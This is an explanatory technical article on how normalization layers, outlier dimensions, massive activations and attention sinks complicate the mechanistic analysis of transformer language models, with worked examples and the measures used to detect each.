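# Normalization layers and outlier dimensions as obstacles to mechanistic analysis of transformers

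## How a transformer normalizes its activations, and why that hinders circuit analysis

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what computation a trained network performs from its weights and internal values (its activations). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. The usual method is to split the network into parts, measure what each part contributes, and trace how the parts feed one another. This works well as long as the contributions add up. In a transformer they mostly do, except for normalization, which recurs at every layer and rescales a token's whole vector by a number computed from that vector. Trained models add a second difficulty, because a few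 coordinates and a few tokens carry values far larger than the rest, and these can dominate the number by which normalization divides.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in an embedding matrix. It then keeps one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

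Each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, all much shorter than the stream (often 64 or 128 coordinates). The dot product of one token's query with another token's key, after a softmax, determines how much attention the first token gives the second. The head then averages the values, weighted by attention, multiplies the average by an output matrix, and adds the result to the first token's stream. Heads therefore move information between tokens. The feed-forward layer treats each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons, typically four times as many as the stream's coordinates), and multiplies by a second matrix to get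 back to the stream's size.

Because everything passes through a sum, an analyst can measure the strength of the connection between an early layer and any later one by multiplying the matrix with which the early layer writes by the matrix with which the later layer reads. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. In a one-layer model with attention and no feed-forward layer, the whole computation expands into a sum of one term for the direct path from embedding to unembedding and one term for each head, so they could study each term on its own. To do this, they left normalization out of the equations.

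### LayerNorm, RMSNorm and the pre-norm block

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation to make training faster and more stable. For a vector x with d coordinates,

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + β

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the d coordinates. Most implementations add a tiny constant under the square root when computing σ to avoid division by zero. The vectors γ and β hold a learned gain and offset for each coordinate, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication.

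Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that LayerNorm owes its success to the division and that the subtraction of the mean is dispensable. Their version drops the mean and the offset:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x), with RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm on the tasks tested and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. Ignoring gain and offset, the two operations give the same output when the mean of x is zero, and both place every vector on a sphere of radius √d, so doubling x does not change the output. The denominator, σ in LayerNorm or RMS(x) in RMSNorm, is the normalization scale. The model computes it separately for every token at every normalization layer.

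In most analyses the model is pre-norm, meaning that normalization acts on what a layer reads and leaves the stream itself alone. With x as the stream at the start of a block, m as the stream halfway through and x′ as the stream at the end,

m = x + Attention(LN(x))

x′ = m + FeedForward(LN(m))

One more normalization follows the last block, just before the unembedding, so a pre-norm model with 96 layers, such as GPT-3, normalizes each token's vector 193 times. The original transformer was post-norm, meaning it normalized the stream itself after each addition, as in m = LN(x + Attention(x)). Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, traced the unstable training of post-norm models to large gradients near the output at initialization. Their post-norm translation model reached a BLEU score (a measure of translation quality) of 8.45 without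 a slow ramp-up of the learning rate, against about 34 with it. Their pre-norm models trained well without the ramp-up. The pre-norm design also suits interpretability, because the stream stays a plain running sum from the first layer to the last, whereas a post-norm model rescales that sum twice in every block.

### What folds into the weights and what does not

Most of LayerNorm is harmless. Subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map: it deletes the component of x along the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and leaves the rest. Write P for that map. Multiplying by the gains is also linear, and adding the offsets is adding a constant. Suppose the layer that follows multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a bias b. Then

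W · LayerNorm(x) + b = (W · diag(γ) · P) · x / σ + (Wβ + b)

where diag(γ) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. The two brackets contain only learned constants, so an analyst can compute them once and use them as a new weight matrix and a new bias. Researchers call this folding. It leaves the model's function exactly as it was. For RMSNorm only the gains need folding, and the developers of the library TransformerLens accordingly tell users, in the documentation of its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, to switch off the steps for offsets and means.

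TransformerLens, which many interpretability researchers use to load and inspect models, applied folding by default until version 3.0 made it opt-in. Code written for the older behaviour can now run on unfolded weights, and the developers warn in *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* that attributions computed from raw weights are wrong.

The division by σ remains, and no constant matrix can reproduce it, because σ depends on x. Batch normalization, an older technique, avoids this problem. It computes its statistics from many training examples and uses fixed estimates of them after training, so the whole operation can be folded into the weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that training transformers with batch normalization might be worth trying. However, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that batch normalization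 performs worse than LayerNorm in language models, because the data differ between training and use.

Even the division is easy at one point, before the first attention layer. In models that keep position information out of the residual stream, as those of Elhage and colleagues do, the stream there holds only the token's embedding. Its scale is therefore a fixed number for each vocabulary item, so the analyst can normalize the embedding matrix once and then ignore that normalization layer.

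### A two-number example

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and is normalized by RMSNorm with both gains equal to 1. (LayerNorm would turn any two unequal numbers into 1 and −1, so it would illustrate the problem poorly.) One component has written a = (3, 0) and another has written b = (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4). Its scale is √(25/2), about 3.54, and the normalized vector is (0.85, 1.13). Normalizing a and b separately gives (1.41, 0) and (0, 1.41), which add up to (1.41, 1.41). The next layer receives (0.85, 1.13), so an analyst can't find its input by normalizing each component's output separately and adding the results.

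Suppose the second component writes (0, 40) instead of (0, 4). The scale rises to 28.4, and the first coordinate of the normalized vector falls from 0.85 to 0.11. The component that wrote a has not changed, but its effect on the next layer is an eighth of what it was. A component's contribution after normalization therefore depends on everything else in the vector.

If we delete a and keep b = (0, 4), the stream normalizes to (0, 1.41). The second coordinate has risen from 1.13, although a never wrote to it, so a later head that reads only that coordinate will still behave differently. Baroni and colleagues make the general point that, through the scale, each component affects almost every component downstream of it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to draw a circuit diagram with a few parts and a few arrows between them, since strictly speaking nearly all the arrows exist. How much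 they matter in practice varies with the component and has to be measured.

Elhage and colleagues handle the problem by treating the scale as a variable weight. A normalization layer divides every computational path through it at a given token by the same number, so those paths can still be compared with one another. Paths through different normalization layers have different divisors, so comparing their importance is not straightforward.

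### The methods that normalization complicates

A circuit is a small set of model components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. The best-known example is the pair of heads behind what Elhage and colleagues named induction. A head in an early layer copies information about each token's predecessor, and a later head uses it to find what came after the current token the last time it appeared, which lets the model continue a repeated phrase.

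Activation patching directly tests whether a component matters. The analyst runs the model on two inputs, replaces one activation in the first run with its counterpart from the second, lets the rest of the network recompute, and measures how the output changes. Each patch needs its own run, so testing many thousands of candidates takes a lot of compute.

Attribution patching approximates activation patching with less compute. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which estimates the effect of all possible patches from two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate's accuracy depends on how close to linear the network is between the two values.

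Direct logit attribution measures what a component adds to a logit without passing through later layers. The analyst applies the final normalization to the component's output, using the scale recorded during the real run, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. Treating the recorded scale as a constant is called frozen normalization. It makes the normalization layer linear and the contributions additive, but it ignores that the scale would have been different without the component.

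A steering vector is a direction that an experimenter adds to the residual stream while the model runs, in order to change its behaviour, for example to make its answers more polite. The method is appealing because the stream is additive, so a vector added at one layer should still be there at the next. But the vector also contributes to every later normalization scale, so normalization shrinks the rest of the stream more than it would have without the vector, unless the vector cancels part of what was already there.

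Researchers disagree about how much they can infer from the residual stream being additive. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note published on Columbia University's computer science site, argues bluntly against relying on this property. If a vector v is added to the stream at one layer, the stream several layers later will not equal the old one plus v, or plus any simple function of v, because every layer in between computes something different in response. The note attributes this mainly to normalization and the nonlinear functions in the feed-forward layers, and adds that a network without residual connections is a sum of its layers' outputs in the same trivial sense. On this view, interventions like steering do often work, but the evidence for them has to come from experiments because the architecture doesn't guarantee it. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how much each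 nonlinearity contributes, which matters here because normalization is the one that researchers have managed to remove.

### Why the coordinates should not matter, and do

Because layers read from and write to the stream linearly, no individual coordinate should be special. If we replace every stream vector x with Rx, where R is a rotation matrix, we can adjust the weights to match by changing each matrix O that writes to the stream to RO and each matrix W that reads from it to WRᵀ. A reading layer then computes WRᵀRx = Wx, because RᵀR is the identity. Every head and neuron receives the same input as before, so the model's predictions do not change. Normalization barely affects this argument, because a rotation preserves a vector's length and therefore its root mean square. Only the mean subtraction and the per-coordinate gain depend on the axes, and folding moves both into the weights.

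If any rotated version of the model works as well as the original, there is no evident reason for training to favor one set of axes over another, so the residual stream should have no "privileged basis." A feature, meaning a property of the text that the model represents as a direction, should then spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each, which is under 3 percent in a stream of 1,280 coordinates. Asking what coordinate 138 stands for would make little sense. The question is reasonable for a neuron because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

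Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested the first half of this argument in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They trained a model whose RMSNorm had a single gain for all coordinates, and so did not depend on the axes, then rotated the model's weights at random. The loss, about 3.02 nats for their baseline model, changed by less than it does between training runs of the same model with different random seeds.

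Something in training favours particular axes of the residual stream, even though the finished model doesn't need them. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. "Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream", which was prompted by his results, reports such outlier dimensions in smaller models too, including one whose RMSNorm treats all axes alike.

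The normalization scale depends on the squares of these coordinates. If 1,279 coordinates have a size of about 1 and one has a size of 20, the scale rises by about 15 percent, which may be tolerable for analysis. If the large coordinate instead has a size of 1,000, as in the massive activations that appear at a few tokens, the scale is about 28, and every other coordinate reaches the next layer at about 1/28 of the size it would otherwise have.

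## Checking a model for outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

Large values determine much of what a normalization layer does to a token, so an analyst should locate a model's large values before attributing an output to any component. This takes only forward passes. The analyst runs the model on about a hundred passages of ordinary text and saves the residual stream after every block and the attention pattern of every head. For one passage at one layer, the saved stream is a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate.

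An outlier dimension is a column of this table that holds large values in many rows. A massive activation is a single cell, hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical one, usually in the row of the first token or of a punctuation mark. An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention despite carrying little relevant content, so the analyst has to look for it in the attention patterns. Massive activations and sinks often fall on the same token, for reasons the next section explains, but a model can have one without the other.

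The beginning-of-sequence token and the numerical precision both affect the results. Most models are meant to be run with this token in front of the text, and without it an ordinary word takes the first position. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) therefore tested each model with and without the token, and found that it matters considerably in Google's Gemma models. They also had to run the Gemma 3 models in 32-bit arithmetic, because some activations exceed the range of 16-bit numbers (about 65,500) and become infinite.

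### From BERT to large language models

Early work looked for outlier dimensions in a model's weights. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in masked words. BERT is post-norm, so each layer ends in a LayerNorm whose gains and offsets act directly on the residual stream. They marked a coordinate as an outlier if its gain and its offset both lay at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. In the base model, which has 768 coordinates, this rule picked out coordinates 308 and 381. Setting their gains and offsets to zero in all 12 layers changed only 48 of about 110 million parameters but raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two randomly chosen coordinates gave a loss of 2.31 on average. They had to relax the rule to two standard deviations for RoBERTa (a retrained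 BERT) and to a third of the layers for the largest BERT.

Disabling the two coordinates after fine-tuning BERT on a set of language-understanding tasks lowered scores by up to 44 points, but disabling them before fine-tuning lowered scores by at most 3 points. So the fine-tuned model depends on these coordinates, but BERT can learn to do without them during fine-tuning.

In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated the damage over five fine-tuning runs. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, removing the two coordinates cut accuracy from 84.5 to 58.4 percent, while removing two random ones left it at 84.5. Some coordinates with unusually large parameters turned out to be harmless, so they added a condition to the definition that removing an outlier must do at least five times more damage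 to accuracy. They also found that the size of the stream in these coordinates correlates with how often a token occurs in the training data, and that BERT's heavy attention to special tokens and punctuation disappears when the outliers are removed. They found outliers in an image model but none in a protein model or an audio model, and suggested that this might be because the latter two have vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens.

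*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) studies outliers in activations instead of weights because they interfere with quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. When one value is very large, all the others have to be rounded more coarsely. The paper counts a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value reaches 6 in at least 25 percent of the layers and at 6 percent of the tokens. A 13-billion-parameter model produced up to 150,000 such values in a 2,048-token passage, all in at most seven coordinates. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, setting the six outlier coordinates to zero raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 600 to 1,000 percent, compared with about 0.1 percent for the same number of random coordinates.

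Later work revised this picture in two ways. First, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 outlier dimensions per layer in a model with only 200 million parameters, whereas Dettmers and colleagues had described a sudden shift at around 6.7 billion parameters, after which outliers affect every layer. However, the two groups counted outliers differently. Elhage and colleagues included any coordinate that exceeded 6 even once in a batch of 131,072 tokens, so they showed that large values occur in small models, but not whether these are as systematic as in large ones. Second, work in 2024 distinguished massive activations from outlier dimensions.

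### A threshold and a kurtosis test for outlier dimensions

The threshold of 6 comes from Dettmers and colleagues, who found that if they kept every coordinate with a value above 6 in 16-bit precision, the rest could go into 8 bits with almost no loss of quality. Elhage and colleagues checked that 6 picks out the extreme tail in their own models and that other thresholds give similar results. But 6 is meaningful only relative to the scale of the stream. The median absolute value in the middle layers is about 0.2 in Meta's LLaMA2-7B and 0.4 in LLaMA2-13B, so 6 is about 30 times the median in the first and 15 times in the second. An analyst should report the median with any count of outliers.

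Kurtosis needs no threshold. For a token's vector x with mean μ and standard deviation σ across its d coordinates,

kurtosis(x) = [(1/d) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Elhage and colleagues compute the kurtosis of each token's d coordinates in the residual stream and take the mean over many tokens. They argue that this mean should be 3 if the stream has no privileged basis, since each feature then points in a random direction relative to the axes. Drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and rescaling the result gives a random direction, because the distribution of such points is the same in every direction. Each feature therefore contributes Gaussian numbers to the d coordinates. Multiplying Gaussian numbers by a constant, or adding independent ones, gives Gaussian numbers again, so the token's vector should look like d draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. Heavier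 tails give a higher value.

As a control, the analyst multiplies all the saved vectors by one fixed random rotation matrix and computes the kurtosis again. In a stream of 1,280 coordinates, the rotation spreads a value of 20 in one coordinate over all of them, at about 0.56 each, and the heavy tail disappears. Elhage and colleagues measured a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 after rotation and far higher before it, so the excess must come from how the activations line up with the original axes. They used the same measure to test what causes this alignment, including the role of the optimizer, which a later section covers.

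A kurtosis well above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. If every feature had its own coordinate and the features' strengths were Gaussian, the basis would be as privileged as possible and the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues think this is unlikely because they expect most features to be absent from most tokens, which produces heavy tails.

Kurtosis also doesn't show which coordinates are large or distinguish outlier dimensions from massive activations. A vector with 1,279 Gaussian coordinates of standard deviation 1 and one coordinate of 20 has a kurtosis of about 74. If that one coordinate is 1,000 instead, the kurtosis is about 1,275, close to the highest value possible for a vector of this length. If only the first of 1,024 tokens contains the value of 1,000 and all other tokens have a kurtosis of 3, the average over tokens is about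 4.2, which looks like a mild version of a widespread effect. Computing the first token's kurtosis separately helps avoid this misreading.

One check uses only the model's weights and needs no text. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each attention matrix reads from or writes to each coordinate of the residual stream, and flagged coordinates more than four standard deviations above the mean. This recovered BERT's coordinates 308 and 381 and, in LLaMA2-7B, coordinate 2533, which holds massive activations. But it flagged 54 coordinates in at least three layers of LLaMA2-7B, while the activation-based criteria give only 12 (10 outlier dimensions and 2 with massive activations). Large weights are a quick way to find candidates, but the analyst still has to look at the activations.

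### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an activation massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same layer. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 activations per layer. The four largest values are about 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median is 0.2. These four are in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. LLaMA2-13B has only two, both at the first token. Mixtral-8x7B also has them at other punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

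To compare massive activations with outlier dimensions, Sun and colleagues applied the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues to 100 passages. They found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations. In the image model MAE ViT-L, coordinate 927 is large at every token, but there are no massive activations. Tests based on LayerNorm weights do not separate the two phenomena, because an extreme LayerNorm weight that earlier researchers found in LLaMA2-13B belongs to coordinate 2100, which holds a massive activation.

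Finding a massive activation does not show that the model needs it. When Sun and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2, perplexity went to infinity. When they set them to their average over 100 passages, perplexity stayed at 5.47, which suggests that the model uses them as constants. Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on many newer models. Zeroing raised perplexity from 7.26 to over 18,000 in LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Microsoft's Phi-4 and from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B. They also found no property that reliably predicts which models fail when these activations are zeroed, so the analyst needs to run the test on each model.

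The criterion fails in small models because its threshold of 100 is absolute. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, trained models with 51 to 380 million parameters and examined Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints from throughout training. Small models show the same pattern at lower values. In one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the largest value reached about 400 times the median, so the threshold of 1,000 times the median would have missed it.

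They therefore use relative measures, all computed on the vector of the sink token:

- The max-to-median ratio is the largest absolute value divided by the median absolute value. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) introduced the version they follow, which takes the ratio for each layer's output and averages it over natural-language inputs.
- Isolation is the largest ratio between neighbouring values after sorting the coordinates by size. A value near 1 means that the sizes form a continuum, and a high value means that a few coordinates stand apart from the rest.
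- The root mean square of the whole vector is the normalization scale in a model with RMSNorm.

The five largest values that Sun and colleagues list for LLaMA2-13B are 1,264, 781, 51.0, 50.5 and 47.1. They illustrate isolation, although they come from the table for all tokens. The ratios between neighbours are 1.6, 15.3, 1.0 and 1.1, so isolation is about 15 and the first two values form the group that stands apart.

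These measures do not always change together. In the layer just mentioned, the max-to-median ratio rose throughout training. The largest value peaked near step 20,000 and then fell, but the median fell faster. For example, if the largest value drops from 100 to 80 while the median drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the ratio rises from 250 to 400. An analyst who saw only the ratio would conclude that the massive activation was still growing. In Pythia-410m, the ratio had mostly settled by step 10,000, but isolation kept rising, from near 1 to about 17 at step 143,000.

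For normalization, the root mean square matters most, and the largest coordinate may account for little of it. In the 51-million-parameter model, removing the largest coordinate changed the root mean square of the sink token by about 5 percent, because many other coordinates were nearly as large. In the fully trained Pythia-410m, by contrast, the top three coordinates make up 99 percent of the squared length of the vector.

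An analyst can't take the outlier coordinates from a paper about another copy of the model, because they can differ between training runs. Three training runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed had no top-three coordinate in common, and the position of the attention sink also varied. Kovaleva and colleagues had already noticed that Google's and Hugging Face's copies of the same BERT design have their outliers in different places. Within one trained model, the coordinates are stable. McClendon and colleagues found the same top three in ten unrelated passages.

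### The sink rate

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, turned the visual impression of a sink into a number. Let A(i, k) be the attention that token i gives to token k in one head, on a passage of T tokens. Since a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, the average attention that token k receives is

α(k) = [A(k, k) + A(k+1, k) + … + A(T, k)] / (T − k + 1)

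A head has a sink at token k if α(k), its average attention to that token, exceeds a threshold ε. The sink rate is the share of all heads in all layers that have a sink at k, usually with k = 1. "When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models" uses ε = 0.3 and T = 64 tokens, and averages over 100 passages. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly over all visible tokens would give the first token an average of about 0.07. There is no principled way to pick ε. The paper uses 0.3 because it is strict and because the result changes relatively little with T. The sink rate still tends to fall in longer passages, so rates measured at different lengths are not comparable.

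The table gives the percentage of heads with a sink at the first token in four models, for three types of input.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0.0 |

Sinks hardly depend on the content of the text. Gu and colleagues found them even in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. The zeros in the last column are cases where massive activations occur without a sink. Mistral and LLaMA keep position information out of the residual stream, so if all tokens in the input are the same, their vectors are the same too. Every token then has the massive activations, and attention spreads over all the tokens. GPT-2 adds a different vector to the stream at each position, which keeps the first token distinct.

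The choice of threshold seems to matter less than the choice of position. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) (RoPE is a common way of encoding token positions) describes experiments that force a chosen token to attend only to itself, which increases the sink measure at that token. The trends were the same at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, and the increase appeared at the 8th and 32nd positions as well as the 16th. An analyst who measured only the first token would have missed these sinks. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that in Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, the first position was the most-attended token less than 0.1 percent of the time. It is safer to compute α(k) at every position and see where it peaks. McClendon and colleagues instead look for the position with the largest activations, which suits their purpose but assumes that α(k) peaks there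 too.

A study that covers both massive activations and attention sinks should report a number for each, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) does. Its model without feed-forward layers has a sink ratio of 73.9 percent and a spike (the paper's measure of massive activations) of 637.

### Distorted similarities and principal components

Researchers often use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, to judge whether a model represents two tokens alike. If two tokens have the vectors (1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), they point in opposite directions and their similarity is −1. If both vectors also have a fourth coordinate with the value 20, the dot product is 400 − 3 = 397, the squared length of each vector is 403, and the similarity is 0.985. The three coordinates that distinguish the tokens then have almost no influence on the result.

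Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect by splitting the similarity of u and v into one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), and averaging each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, a 2019 language model, a single coordinate accounted for at least 99 percent of the average similarity. In XLNet's last layer, the top coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged about zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

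A large constant in one coordinate would raise all similarities without changing which pairs are more alike. To test whether the top coordinate does more than this, one can remove it and measure how well the remaining coordinates predict the original similarities. They explained 2.8 percent of the variance in the last layer of XLNet and 4.6 percent in layer 11 of BERT, compared with 99.8 percent in Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The dominant coordinates respond in large part to position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere.

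A similarity score can depend almost entirely on a coordinate that the model's last few layers hardly use. When Timkey and van Schijndel set such coordinates to zero in one late layer at a time, the predictions of GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed. Kovaleva and colleagues did see severe damage in XLNet and a similar effect in GPT-2, but they zeroed their outliers in every layer at once.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, has the same weakness. If 99 coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and one has a standard deviation of 20, that one coordinate accounts for 80 percent of the total variance and becomes the first component. A massive activation can have this effect even if it occurs at only one token. Suppose one token in 1,000 has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate of a 1,280-coordinate stream, and everything else has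 a variance of 1. That coordinate then accounts for about 44 percent of the variance, and the first component does little more than separate that token from the other 999.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested four corrections by comparing the resulting similarities with human ratings of word pairs. Standardizing, which subtracts each coordinate's mean over a corpus and divides by its standard deviation, worked best and helped in all but the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary widely from token to token. For example, if the centred vectors of two tokens are (1, 1, −1, −10) and (1, 1, −1, 10), their cosine similarity is −0.94. Removing the top seven principal components also worked in most layers, but it failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each value with its rank within the vector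 helped in every layer and requires no corpus statistics, but it often helped less than standardizing.

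## How massive activations form and turn the first token into an attention sink

Normalization links massive activations to attention sinks. When a token has a few extreme coordinates, normalization turns it into nearly the same vector in every text, so attention heads can easily single it out. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces this process step by step in the Llama and Qwen families of open models. Other work from 2026 corrects or reframes some of the steps, and researchers still disagree about what a model gains from a sink.

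### Early layers write the values and late layers cancel them

The paper numbers attention and feed-forward layers in one sequence, with odd numbers for attention and even numbers for feed-forward, so LLaMA2-7B has 64 layers. Layer 4, the second feed-forward layer, writes extreme values into a few coordinates of the first token, which until then looked like any other token. These values persist because the residual stream is a running sum, and what layers 5 to 61 add to the same coordinates is typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller. Layer 62 then writes values of about the same size with the opposite sign, which returns the coordinates to normal before the output. In Qwen3-8B, which has 72 layers counted this way, layer 14 writes the extreme values and layers 70 and 72 cancel them.

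### The feed-forward layer as an amplifier

The feed-forward layers in these models are gated. Such a layer multiplies its normalized input h by two matrices, W_gate and W_up. It passes the result of W_gate through a function called SiLU, multiplies it number by number with the result of W_up, and uses a third matrix, W_down, to write to the stream. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers into roughly zero. If the gate values are large and positive, SiLU can be ignored, and the layer writes to coordinate k the sum over all neurons i of

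W_down(k, i) · (gᵢ · h) · (uᵢ · h)

where gᵢ and uᵢ are the rows of W_gate and W_up that belong to neuron i. Every term contains h twice, so the sum is a quadratic function of h and equals hᵀS_k h for some symmetric matrix S_k. For the coordinates that hold massive activations, one eigenvalue λ_k of this matrix is orders of magnitude larger than the others. With s as the matching eigenvector, scaled to length 1, the output is approximately

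λ_k (s · h)²

The layer therefore amplifies tokens that point along s, the trigger direction. Hidden vectors in LLaMA2-7B have 4,096 coordinates, so with the gains folded into the weights, every normalized vector has a length of √4096 = 64. The projection s · h is then 64 cos θ, where θ is the angle between h and s. A cosine of 0.9 gives a projection of 57.6 and a square of about 3,318, while a cosine of 0.05 gives 3.2 and about 10, so the aligned token is amplified 324 times as much. The next equation in the March 2026 preprint, λ√d cos θ, seems to be missing the square. Without it, the ratio would be only 18.

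The coordinates with massive activations have nearly the same s, so they become large together, in proportion to their eigenvalues. The four largest values that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B fit this pattern. The ratios 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7, as expected if each pair belongs to one token.

A quadratic amplifier produces massive activations efficiently, but models can also form them without one. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* also describes 7-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with different feed-forward layers. The largest activation was 3,818 with the gated design and 3,369 with an older ungated one. It was still 688 when a single linear map, which can't square its inputs, replaced the feed-forward layer. In that model the values built up gradually over several layers.

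### Why the first token triggers it

The first token has nothing before it, so it attends only to itself in every head. Each head outputs the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. The heads' outputs add up to one matrix times the token's normalized vector, and this matrix is the same for every prompt. Training can shape the matrix so that it turns whatever token comes first towards s.

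To test how much this depends on the token, the researchers placed each token in the vocabulary at position 0. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and the share was above 98 percent in all seven models tested. The same tokens rarely developed them at later positions. Most of the tokens that didn't develop them at position 0 were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values.

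Full stops and line breaks can also develop massive activations, but through a different mechanism. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the gain vectors of the early normalization layers, so they come out of normalization larger than other tokens. As a result, in many heads such a token attends mostly to itself, whatever the context. It is then transformed by almost the same fixed matrix as a first token.

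In *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025) tested the role of direction by changing it. They used a version of LLaMA-3.2-3B fine-tuned to transcribe speech from sound and video. Fine-tuning had created extra sinks at tokens such as the markers around the audio. When they gave two of these tokens the direction of a nearby ordinary token while keeping their length, both the sinks and the massive activations disappeared. When they gave an ordinary token the direction of the first token, it became a sink with massive activations. They tested only a few positions in one system, but they intervened on direction itself, whereas the vocabulary test shows only that position matters.

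### How normalization turns the spike into a sink

Suppose two of a token's 4,096 coordinates are 2,600 and 1,500 and the rest are about 0.2. Normalization divides them all by about 47, so the next layer receives 55 and 32 in these two coordinates and about 0.004 in the others. Suppose another token has values of 800 and 460 in the same two coordinates. Normalization divides these by about 14, which again gives 55 and 32. The other coordinates, which hold whatever distinguishes the two tokens, are now close to zero in both. In LLaMA2-7B, tokens with massive activations differ in direction before the amplifying layer, but their cosine similarity is close to 1 after it.

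In each head, the key of such a token is therefore about 55 times one row of the key matrix plus 32 times another row, whatever the text. In practice such keys occupy only one or two of a head's dimensions, and the head can learn queries that have a large dot product with them. A moderately higher score is enough to produce a sink. With 64 tokens, a head gives the first token about 90 percent of its attention if that token's score is 6.3 higher than every other token's.

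*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* illustrates this separation of keys with a two-dimensional map of only one sink head and one ordinary head, which is thin evidence. Varying head size is a better test, because a larger head has more dimensions in which to separate the sink's key from the others. With the total size of the attention layer held constant, the sink rate was 11 percent with 512 heads of 8 dimensions each and 52 percent with 16 heads of 256 dimensions each. However, the models with larger heads also had lower perplexity, and the sink rate generally rose with the quality of training in these experiments, so the extra dimensions may be only part of the reason.

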